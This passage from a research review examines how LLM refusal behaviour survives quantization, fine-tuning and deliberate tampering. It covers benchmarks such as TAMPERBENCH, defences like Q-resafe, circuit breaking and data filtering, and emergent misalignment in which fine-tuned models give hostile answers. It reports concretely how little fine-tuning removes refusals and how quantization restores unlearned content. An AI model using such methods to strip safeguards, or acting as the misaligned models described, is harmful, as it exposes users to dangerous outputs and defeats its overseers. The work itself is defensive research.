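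Selection is another problem. Kaya ran the full set of controls only where 4-bit rounding had already produced a shift, so the real rounding error was likely to look stronger than a typical random one. The results are consistent with every weight change of this size pushing refusal somewhat one way or the other, so they do not show that rounding errors are unusually harmful.

Other quantization methods produce different errors and had different effects. The table compares the rise in loss with the change in compliance, again in the setting where each model had shifted.

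| Format | Qwen2.5-3B: loss | Qwen2.5-3B: compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: loss | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +0.080 | +4.8 | +0.032 | +1.0 |
| Nearest value, 4 bits | +0.144 | +6.2 | +0.038 | −10.3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | Failed | Failed | +0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | +0.265 | −0.7 | +0.069 | −16.0 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the format that raised the loss most had no clear effect on compliance. Llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format did not significantly change either model's compliance, and Kadadekar also found only small changes with it. The two studies disagree about other formats. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 21 percentage points below the original's, while Kaya's GPTQ version became less compliant. The studies used different requests and different quantized copies,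 and if the exact rounding error matters, two copies made with the same method may behave differently.

Kaya also looked for a warning sign inside the models. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a chat model's activations. The real rounding error shifted both models' activations along this direction, consistent with their behaviour, but the activations of several versions whose behaviour had not changed shifted in the same way. Kadadekar likewise found that this direction was almost intact in versions that had lost most of their refusals.

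### Squared damage to the loss, proportional changes in refusal

These results suggest a reason why the loss is a poor guide to refusal. This is an inference from Kaya's measurements, and no one has established it.

Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of a weight change. A refusal rate has no such minimum. Let mᵢ be the margin by which a model prefers refusing request i to complying with it. Changing the weights by a·E, where E is the rounding error and a its scale, moves the margin to about

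mᵢ + a·gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the margin in the direction of E. Nothing in training forces that slope to be zero. If a share ρ of requests lies within each unit of margin near the boundary, and the average slope there is ḡ, the refusal rate changes by about

a · ρ · ḡ.

Suppose ρ is 0.2 and ḡ is −0.3. The full rounding error then lowers the refusal rate by 6 points, half the error lowers it by 3, and the mirrored error raises it by 6. If the full error raises the loss by 0.04, half the error should raise it by 0.01 and the mirrored error by 0.04. Random noise pushes some requests towards refusal and others towards compliance, so ḡ is near zero on average and the refusal rate barely changes, even though many individual answers do.

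Kaya's scaled versions allow a check:

| Scale of the error | Qwen2.5-3B: loss | Qwen2.5-3B: compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: loss | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (mirrored) | +0.131 | −3.0 | +0.061 | +3.7 |
| ½ | +0.033 | +2.7 | +0.005 | −5.8 |
| 1 | +0.144 | +6.2 | +0.038 | −10.3 |
| 2 | +0.855 | +10.7 | +0.224 | −17.8 |

The double-size error is four times the half-size one, so an effect proportional to the error should be 4 times as large, and one proportional to its square 16 times as large. The change in compliance was 4.0 times as large in Qwen2.5-3B and 3.1 times in Llama-3.2-3B, so it was roughly proportional to the error. The rise in loss was 26 times as large in Qwen and 45 times in Llama. The loss therefore grew faster than the square of the error, probably because the double-size error is too large for the curvature estimate to hold.

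The half-size error in Llama-3.2-3B matters most in practice. It raised the loss by only 0.005, which a routine check would probably miss, but it produced more than half of the full change in behaviour.

The fit is imperfect. If the effect were strictly proportional, the mirrored shifts would be as large as the real ones, but the mirrored shifts were only about half as large in Qwen2.5-3B and a third as large in Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya also measured the loss on the original model's own replies to harmless requests, which is not the loss that training minimized. In Llama-3.2-3B, the mirrored error raised this loss more than the real one did, so the slope of this loss was not exactly zero.

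A much larger study, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), supports the same reasoning for ordinary text. It examined 802 quantized, pruned or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, recording how often a copy's most likely next token differed from the original's. It also measured the KL divergence between their predictions, which is zero when they are identical and, for small changes, grows with the square of the change. The share of changed tokens grew almost exactly with the square root of the divergence, so it was roughly proportional to the change itself. Copies with half the divergence had about 71% as many changed tokens.

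Felicio also found that these alterations pushed close decisions towards a reversal about as often as away from one. For a model to refuse more or less often overall, its decisions on many borderline requests must move the same way. That is plausible if those decisions all depend on a single direction in the activations, but nobody has shown that this causes the shifts in refusal.

If this account is right, the rise in a model's loss after quantization does not necessarily predict how its refusals change. Two models could have the same rise in loss while one refuses more often and the other less often, and a model with a more sharply curved loss could keep the same refusal rate.

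### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of safety-trained chat models in random directions and measured how often the models still behaved safely. Safety stayed near its original level within the "safety basin", their term for a region around the trained weights, and dropped sharply outside it.

The near-zero average change across Kaya's random versions is consistent with such a basin. But a basin that looks flat on average can still slope in particular directions. If moving the weights one way raises the refusal rate by 6 points and moving them the opposite way lowers it by 6, the average change is zero. A basin therefore gives some reassurance about random noise, but much less about a particular quantized copy, because that copy's error has a single fixed direction.

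### When quantization brings back unlearned content

Quantization can also undo a small change that a developer made on purpose. Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific content from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) tested whether unlearning survives quantization. Models unlearned with methods designed to protect their other abilities retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

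The group thinks this happens because these methods change the weights too little. In the rounding example from the first section, neighbouring 4-bit values are 0.0714 apart, and every weight between 0.250 and 0.321 becomes 0.286. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.29, both values round to 0.286. A change of 0.001 would alter the stored value of only about one weight in 71. At 8 bits the steps are about 18 times finer, so more of the change survives. The group proposes unlearning with a higher learning rate in the most relevant parts of the network, which moves those weights further.

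Unlike the shifts Kaya measured, which push the model in an arbitrary direction, this rounding removes a specific earlier change. Safety training is also a fairly small change to a pre-trained model, so rounding could in principle erase some of it too. The audits show that 4-bit rounding doesn't usually do this. Many quantized models refuse about as often as the originals, and some refuse more.

### Keeping refusals through quantization

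The simplest precaution is to use more bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed a refusal rate significantly after correction. Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B in smaller groups of weights, or with a mixture of 4 and 6 bits, did not remove the shift in its refusal rate. Kaya recommends comparing each 4-bit version directly with its original, because none of the measurements predicted which versions' refusal rates would shift.

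A second approach keeps the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and rounds the rest. Chen and colleagues find these weights by multiplying each one by the gradient of the loss on a set of sample responses. Under one of their changed sampling settings, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 29.8% of harmful requests. That rose to 37.1% after ordinary 4-bit AWQ, but only to 30.6% with the selected weights protected. Each protected weight takes four times as much memory as a 4-bit weight.

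*Q-resafe*, the paper's main method, briefly retrains the quantized model instead. It gives the original and quantized models the same prompts, then trains the quantized one to prefer the original's responses, updating only the weights most relevant to safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled after quantization. Before quantization, it fulfilled 0.3%.

| Precision | *Q-resafe* | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT |
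|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.6% | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| 4 bits | 1.8% | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% |
| 3 bits | 5.9% | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| 2 bits | 12.4% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% |

AQLM and LLM-QAT include some fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, so their figures combine the effects of rounding and further training. *Q-resafe* removed most of the damage at 4 bits but left a clear gap at 2 bits. Most of its benefit seems to come from preference training, because ordinary preference training on all the weights of another 4-bit version reached the same 2.4% compliance, though it took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2. The paper's tests of general usefulness do not show whether the repaired models refuse more harmless requests.

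For the key-value cache, the remedy depends on where a model represents refusal. A few channels, or dimensions, of the cache hold much larger values than the rest. When all channels share one scale, these large values wipe out smaller ones, as in the rounding example. Xu and colleagues show that giving each channel its own scale removes this fraction of the squared error in the channels that matter for safety:

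1 − (mean squared range of those channels) / (largest range)².

If the range of these channels is a tenth of the largest channel's, separate scales remove 99% of the error. If these channels are the largest, separate scales remove almost none of it, and the developer has to keep the critical layers at 16 bits. A test with 20 requests was enough to choose the right remedy for all nine main models and one held-out model. The full procedure took about 35 minutes of GPU time and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

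Developers could also make the safety training more robust. Liu and colleagues (*Aligned but Fragile*, 2026) propose using zeroth-order optimization, which estimates each update by comparing the loss at randomly shifted weights and so tends to favour regions where the loss is flatter. Watts and colleagues found that flatter pre-training reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding, but they measured only loss and general ability. Flatness should help most against random noise and large errors. If refusal changes in proportion to a specific rounding error, a flat loss would not be enough, and the training would have to reduce the slope of the refusal margin in that direction too.

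## How well does safety behaviour survive further fine-tuning?

Refusals often do not survive further fine-tuning, even when the new data is harmless. In one recent test, training on 100 everyday instructions raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled from 6% to 75%. Deliberate tampering worked on all 21 models in a 2026 benchmark, including those with special defences. Safeguards built in during pre-training have lasted longer, but researchers have tested them only on fairly small models. None of these studies varied how long a model was pre-trained.

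### Accidental loss

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals even if the user does not intend it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in newer models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on random examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave the models Qi and colleagues' set of harmful requests and had a language model judge the replies.

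The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled and its MMLU score. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The group applied ASAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimization, during fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful requests fulfilled | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
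| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 100 examples, ASAM | 63.3% | 59.6% | 32.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen lost about 9% of its MMLU score above random guessing and Llama lost 31%. Guo and colleagues describe this loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored close to random guessing. Full fine-tuning was therefore quite destructive in this experiment, and a developer who checked general ability would have noticed a problem in Llama. Qwen is more worrying, because most of its refusals disappeared while its MMLU score barely fell.

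Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples did not weaken refusals in either model, but 5,000 examples weakened them considerably in Llama. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the smaller number of trained weights may not be the only reason for the difference.

Extra safety training did not reliably help. The group first trained copies of both models on 256 or about 10,000 more examples of refusals, until they fulfilled none of the harmful requests in the test. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama copies fulfilled 86% and 60% of the requests, and the Qwen copies 72% and 68%.

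Careful selection of the harmless data did not preserve safety behaviour either. Earlier work had attributed the loss to a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 examples with the least conflict, but the Llama models fine-tuned on them still fulfilled 53 to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63 to 83% after fine-tuning on random examples.

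The damage was easy to repair. Ten examples of refusals brought harmful compliance back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. A developer who fine-tunes a model can therefore protect its refusals with few examples, but only if they know the refusals need protection.

How much safety behaviour a model loses also depends on the model and the training settings. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 100 maths problems and scored their replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. (This is Max Springer, not the Springer who led the study of catastrophic overtraining.) Full fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. The group trained Qwen at twice Llama's learning rate, which may explain part of the gap.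 With LoRA, Llama's score did not rise.

### Misalignment that appears late in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the new data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it then gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. ("Overtrained" in their title means fine-tuned for too many steps.) They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings. The secure-code copy served as a control because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat. They ran the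 whole experiment twice.

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly misaligned in both runs, and three more did so in one run. Larger models were more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity, but that figure depends heavily on a few models above 200 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved throughout fine-tuning. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before its misalignment became statistically significant. Stopping then would have avoided most of the harm with little loss of task performance, though the stopped models may already have been slightly misaligned, since a real difference can fall short of significance. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints are not public, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task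 performance.

Early stopping failed when the new task was closer to the behaviour being tested. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No checkpoint had both normal alignment scores and 90% of the task performance. The test includes questions about harm and human safety, which overlap much more with reckless medical advice than with insecure code.

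Stopping early also does little to prevent the loss of refusals that Guo and colleagues measured. Their Llama model lost most of its refusals after 100 examples, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 had been trained on about 1,000 examples of insecure code at its last safe checkpoint. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 is a far larger model, and its fine-tuning used LoRA.

### Why refusals are so easy to lose

One explanation is that safety training changes very little of what a model does. Qi and colleagues argued in a later paper (ICLR 2025) that it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which would make refusals fragile.

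Suppose a model without safety training opens its reply to 90% of harmful requests by complying, and 95% of those replies give usable help. It fulfils about 86% of the requests. Safety training then lowers the chance of a compliant opening to 1% and changes nothing else, so the model fulfils about 1%. Nearly all replies in ordinary instruction data start by answering the question. If fine-tuning on this data raises the chance of a compliant opening to 80%, the model fulfils 76% of harmful requests, although it has learned nothing new about harmful subjects.

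An experiment by Guo and colleagues partly supports this account. They made their fine-tuned Llama models start every reply with an apology. The model with about 10,000 extra safety examples then fulfilled 2% of harmful requests, down from 60%. The model with 256 extra examples still fulfilled 35% after apologizing, down from 86%, so the opening words are not the whole explanation.

Refusals also seem to depend on a small share of the weights. According to Springer and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. This doesn't show that harmless fine-tuning will damage safety behaviour. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, including that 3%, but the effect on safety behaviour depends on the direction of the change.

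Guo and colleagues locate the damage close to the model's output. At each layer, they measured how strongly the activations favoured words used to refuse or to comply. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal started growing earlier and ended up stronger. The model apparently still recognised the requests as ones to refuse, which is consistent with how few examples were needed to restore its refusals.

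Another test involved copying activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence that the final layer is responsible for the loss, because a model computes its next token directly from that layer's activations. Copying them would transfer almost any difference between two models, wherever it arose.

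### Does gradient descent drift towards safety-relevant weights?

Springer and colleagues argue that even if refusals depend on only a few directions among billions of weights, harmless fine-tuning reaches those directions because the curvature of the loss bends its path towards them. By contrast, a random change to a model with a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions would have, on average, only one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

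They estimate damage with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities. For a small change Δ, the damage to safety behaviour is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, the earlier estimate for the loss with F in place of the Hessian. The argument needs three conditions:

- F is large in only a few directions, so that safety behaviour is sensitive to those and to little else.
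- At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient is nearly at right angles to the sensitive directions.
- As the weights move, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards the sensitive directions.

Let *t* be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weights have then moved by about

−t·g + ½t²·Hg,

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its Hessian. The first term hardly touches the sensitive directions, but the second can. If γ is the strength of Hg in those directions, scaled by how sensitive they are, the drift into them grows as ½γt². Damage is half the square of the drift, so it grows as

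γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. Safety behaviour would seem stable at first and then collapse, which matches some reports of sudden failures.

This law assumes that the model's safety behaviour is already optimal, so small changes in the weights have no first-order effect on it. A weaker version of the assumption in the paper's appendix also rules out first-order effects. Both versions are open to doubt, because Kaya's quantization experiments found that refusal rates moved roughly in proportion to the rounding error, in either direction. Refusal rates are not the same as the probability score in the theory, but if real models do have first-order effects, damage can begin at the first step of fine-tuning, even without curvature.

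The proof also has a gap. The estimate ½ΔᵀFΔ leaves out higher-order terms, which the paper bounds by a constant C times t³. The predicted damage grows as t⁴, which is smaller than t³ when *t* is small, so the omitted terms can cancel all of it. The next table uses γ = 1 and C = 0.1.

| Training time *t* | Predicted damage, γ²t⁴/8 | Possible error, Ct³ | Guaranteed damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | None |
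| 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.006 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.051 | 0.051 | None |
| 1.6 | 0.819 | 0.410 | 0.410 |

The theorem guarantees damage only when *t* is above 8C/γ², and by then the weights may have moved too far for the approximation to hold. The proof as written does not establish that real models follow the fourth-power law, though they may still do so.

Experiments have not established it either. The group did not track how damage grows over training time or measure γ, which would take too much computation. They found that F has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, but they estimated F from only 100 safe responses. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the estimate would have shown some concentration regardless.

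Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score, essentially ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the actual change in the weights, after fine-tuning on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the datasets that did the most harm had higher scores than the harmless ones, with one exception. With LoRA, the scores did not correspond to the amount of harm. They present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but a developer would have to fine-tune the model before computing it.

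Guo and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result about curvature. In their models, safety training shrank the Fisher information matrix for safety about 100-fold in most layers, which suggests that aligned models are flatter in the directions that matter for refusal. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the matrix's largest eigenvalue about 11-fold in part of the final layer, while the corresponding value for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. The researchers argue that this renewed sharpness disrupts refusals.

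The sharpness could instead be a result of the lost refusals. Guo and colleagues built their matrix from the gradients of the log-probability of refusing, which shrink as refusal becomes more likely. If a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability p, the squared gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusing is (1 − p)². That is 0.0001 when the model refuses with 99% probability and 0.01 at 90%. A model that has become less likely to refuse will therefore look sharper by this measure, whatever the cause. There is fairly good evidence that refusals are concentrated, but so far little that curvature steers harmless fine-tuning towards them.

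### Deliberate tampering

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can try many ways of changing it and keep the most effective. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well open models withstand this by testing 21 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters each, against nine threats. Two of the threats fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal activations while it runs.

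For each combination of model and threat, the group tried 40 training configurations. An automated judge scored every reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. The group reports the highest average score among versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Without this requirement, some of the versions with the highest scores for harmfulness were too damaged to be much use. One version of Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

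Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test of one threat, Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83, so larger size gave no protection.

Harmless fine-tuning raised the scores much less, with an average of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Because the search kept the most damaging configurations, that figure is closer to a bad case of accidental damage than to a typical one.

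The benchmark also compares base models with their post-trained versions. Base models have had no safety training, so the comparison gives an idea of how much protection safety training still provides after tampering. In Qwen3, the post-trained models scored lower than the base models. Averaged over the malicious threats, Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its base model 0.84, and their worst-case scores were 0.85 and 0.89. In Llama 3, the post-trained models scored higher than the base models, clearly at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

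These differences partly reflect answer quality, because the judge gives better answers higher scores. The post-trained Llama models refused about as often as the base models, so their higher scores seem to come from better answers. The post-trained Qwen models refused more often and gave worse answers. In both families, any remaining protection was small compared with the damage from tampering.

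### Claimed and measured durability

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering. One, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activations, making that text harder for the model to use.

Papers that introduce such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, other researchers have found that the defences withstand only several hundred steps. Stephen Casper also co-authored the benchmark, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

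The benchmark results are consistent with the lower estimate. The released TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case score 0.12 below that of the undefended model, but its MMLU-Pro score before tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. A defence called CRL, which extends circuit breaking, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious fine-tuning. The group then applied seven defences to three models itself, and none of the defences withstood the full set of threats while preserving the model's abilities.

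One reason for the gap is that many defences were designed against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, it cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned brought the score below 0.82 on any model.

Searching many configurations also finds failures that a single test would miss. Suppose 5% of configurations break a defence. One random test has a 95% chance of missing the weakness, but 40 random tests have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of finding at least one failure. The number of fine-tuning steps a defence survives also means little without the learning rate and data, since both determine how much each step changes the model.

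### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that fine-tuning has nothing to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pre-training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 tokens per parameter. They filtered out biology documents that could help someone cause harm. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9% of all documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training.

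Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities. On multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject, the filtered models did about as badly as models that had learned it and then received post-training safeguards. But the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on related text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards did.

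This is the most durable safeguard in any of these studies, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held up when the tests combined fine-tuning with supplying the information. The questions are only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, chosen because they are harmless. 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of what the models saw in pre-training, so the result does not show what a much larger effort could teach them.

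Filtering works against harms that need specialized knowledge. It is less effective against harms that need only a willingness to help, such as writing an abusive message. To prevent those, a model has to recognise the request and refuse it.

### Teaching safety during pre-training

Removing harmful text from pretraining data can even weaken refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of text. After the same kind of instruction and safety training, all the versions refused most harmful requests. The group then fine-tuned each version on the GSM8K maths problems and tested it again.

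| Pre-training data | Harmful requests fulfilled after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus articles on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same plus tags on harmful text | About 8% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. This does not contradict the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who measured models' knowledge of one subject, because Maini and colleagues measured whether models would comply with a wide range of requests, many of which need little special knowledge.

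The tags in the last row are a special token that the group scattered through harmful documents so that the model would learn to associate it with harmful text. SafeBeam, a modified way of generating text, uses this association. At each step it compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. Adding the tags only during instruction training worked much less well, and the model fulfilled about 30% of harmful requests after the maths fine-tuning.

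The 8% figure would not carry over to an open model whose user generates text in the usual way, to the extent that it depends on SafeBeam. The 20% figure comes from changes to the data alone, and their effect stays in the weights. That rate is about half the ordinary model's, which is a substantial improvement but far from full protection. These results cover only one small model and one harmless dataset, with no deliberate tampering.

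Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods to study timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model started with text rated safe and switched to a mixture that included the safety data after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the tokens, so the 100% model never saw that data in pre-training.

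With ordinary text generation, the model that switched at 20% complied with the fewest harmful requests after fine-tuning on maths. With SafeBeam, the model that started earliest did best, probably because SafeBeam depends on a strong association between the tag and harmful text. General ability hardly changed, with average benchmark scores between 35.6% and 37.2%.

A later start also means less safety data. The model that switched at 20% was trained on 480 billion tokens of the mixture, while the one that switched at 60% was trained on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not always give safer models, so the amount cannot be the only factor. But their experiment does not separate amount from timing. They also measured random variation by sampling replies several times, which does not show how much the results would change if they repeated the pre-training.

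### Alignment documents between pre-training and post-training

Adding safety data in a short stage after pre-training would be cheaper than changing the whole run. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of this idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AI systems choose to behave well. A second was trained on the same amount of text about AI systems that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then given the same training in mathematical reasoning and coding.

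The documents had the intended effect on multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations. The model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the best answers, and the model trained on documents about bad behaviour chose the worst. But the gap was smaller than in the earlier study by Tice and colleagues, which introduced the documents, and it shrank further on questions less similar to the documents.

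The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On most tests of chat behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and the one trained on documents about badly behaved ones got similar scores. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the subject of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average scores.

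OpenAI's stage may have been too small. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web text into about 100 billion tokens of safer material, almost 300 times as much as OpenAI used, and mixed it in throughout pre-training. Their material also covered harmful requests directly, whereas OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AI systems. OpenAI left out safety training to avoid obscuring the documents' effect, so the experiment does not show whether such a stage would help refusals survive later fine-tuning.

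## Does longer pre-training make safety behaviour easier to lose?

The evidence is limited and conflicting. In one small model, harmful fine-tuning lowered safety scores faster in later pre-training checkpoints than in earlier ones, but the learning rate also differed between those checkpoints. In another small model, by contrast, a checkpoint pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens kept more of its refusals than one pre-trained on 49 billion, after both had the same safety training and the same further training.

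### Safety training as compression

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024, presented at ACL 2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that models tend to return to their pre-trained behaviour because they learn from far more pre-training text than safety data. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into two parts. Resistance is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during safety training. Rebound is a safety-trained model's tendency to return to that behaviour when someone trains it further.

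Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A good compression program gives likely tokens shorter codes than unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The average code length is therefore the model's loss, measured in bits.

Ji and colleagues treat training as the joint compression of three datasets: the pre-training text, the safety data and the data from a later round of fine-tuning. The model's probability for each response is the average of the three datasets' probabilities, weighted by their sizes. The theorem uses two ratios:

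- k is the amount of pre-training data divided by the amount of safety data, and is very large.
- l is the amount of later fine-tuning data divided by the amount of safety data, and is very small.

If γ₁ measures how well the model compresses the pre-training text and γ₂ how well it compresses the safety data, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant". A little fine-tuning should therefore change the model's fit to the safety data about k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

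For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, k is about 130 (5.93 trillion pre-training tokens divided by 45 billion post-training tokens). Only part of the post-training data concerns safety, so k for the safety data alone is higher. Doubling the pre-training data would double k.

### Problems with the theorem

The theorem compares how fast the model's fit to the safety data changes with how fast its fit to the pre-training text changes. A larger ratio between these rates does not mean that the model loses its safety training faster. In the proof's expressions, doubling the pre-training data roughly halves the first rate and quarters the second, so the ratio doubles even though the fit to the safety data changes more slowly.

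The direction of the change is also doubtful. The paper defines γ as a constant minus the code length, so a higher γ means a shorter code and a better fit. In the proof, fine-tuning raises γ₂, which by that definition would mean a better fit to the safety data, but the paper interprets the rise as a loss.

A more basic problem is that real models learn their datasets in sequence. Suppose harmful requests are answered 80% of the time in the pre-training text and never in the safety data, and both datasets contain such requests in proportion to their size. With k at 130, a model that learned both at once would still comply with about 79% of harmful requests. In practice, a small amount of safety training lowers compliance to a few percent, because it comes last. A theory that ignores order cannot explain why safety training works, so it is a weak basis for predicting how further training undoes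 it.

### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets and saved a copy of each model after each third of the data. Each copy then answered new prompts. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers moves it back towards the pre-trained model, while training an earlier copy on a later copy's answers moves it forwards. The backward direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the two directions use different answers, so the loss may be lower only because the earlier copies' answers are easier to predict.

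To test for rebound, the group trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Another model scored the safety of their responses. Models trained on more safe replies started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Every model's score dropped quickly and then levelled off, which the group attributes to the model approaching its pre-trained behaviour. The same thing happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

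In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in the larger models. This fits poorly with the idea that tokens per parameter drive the effect, since larger models in a family usually have fewer tokens per parameter.

### TinyLlama at different ages

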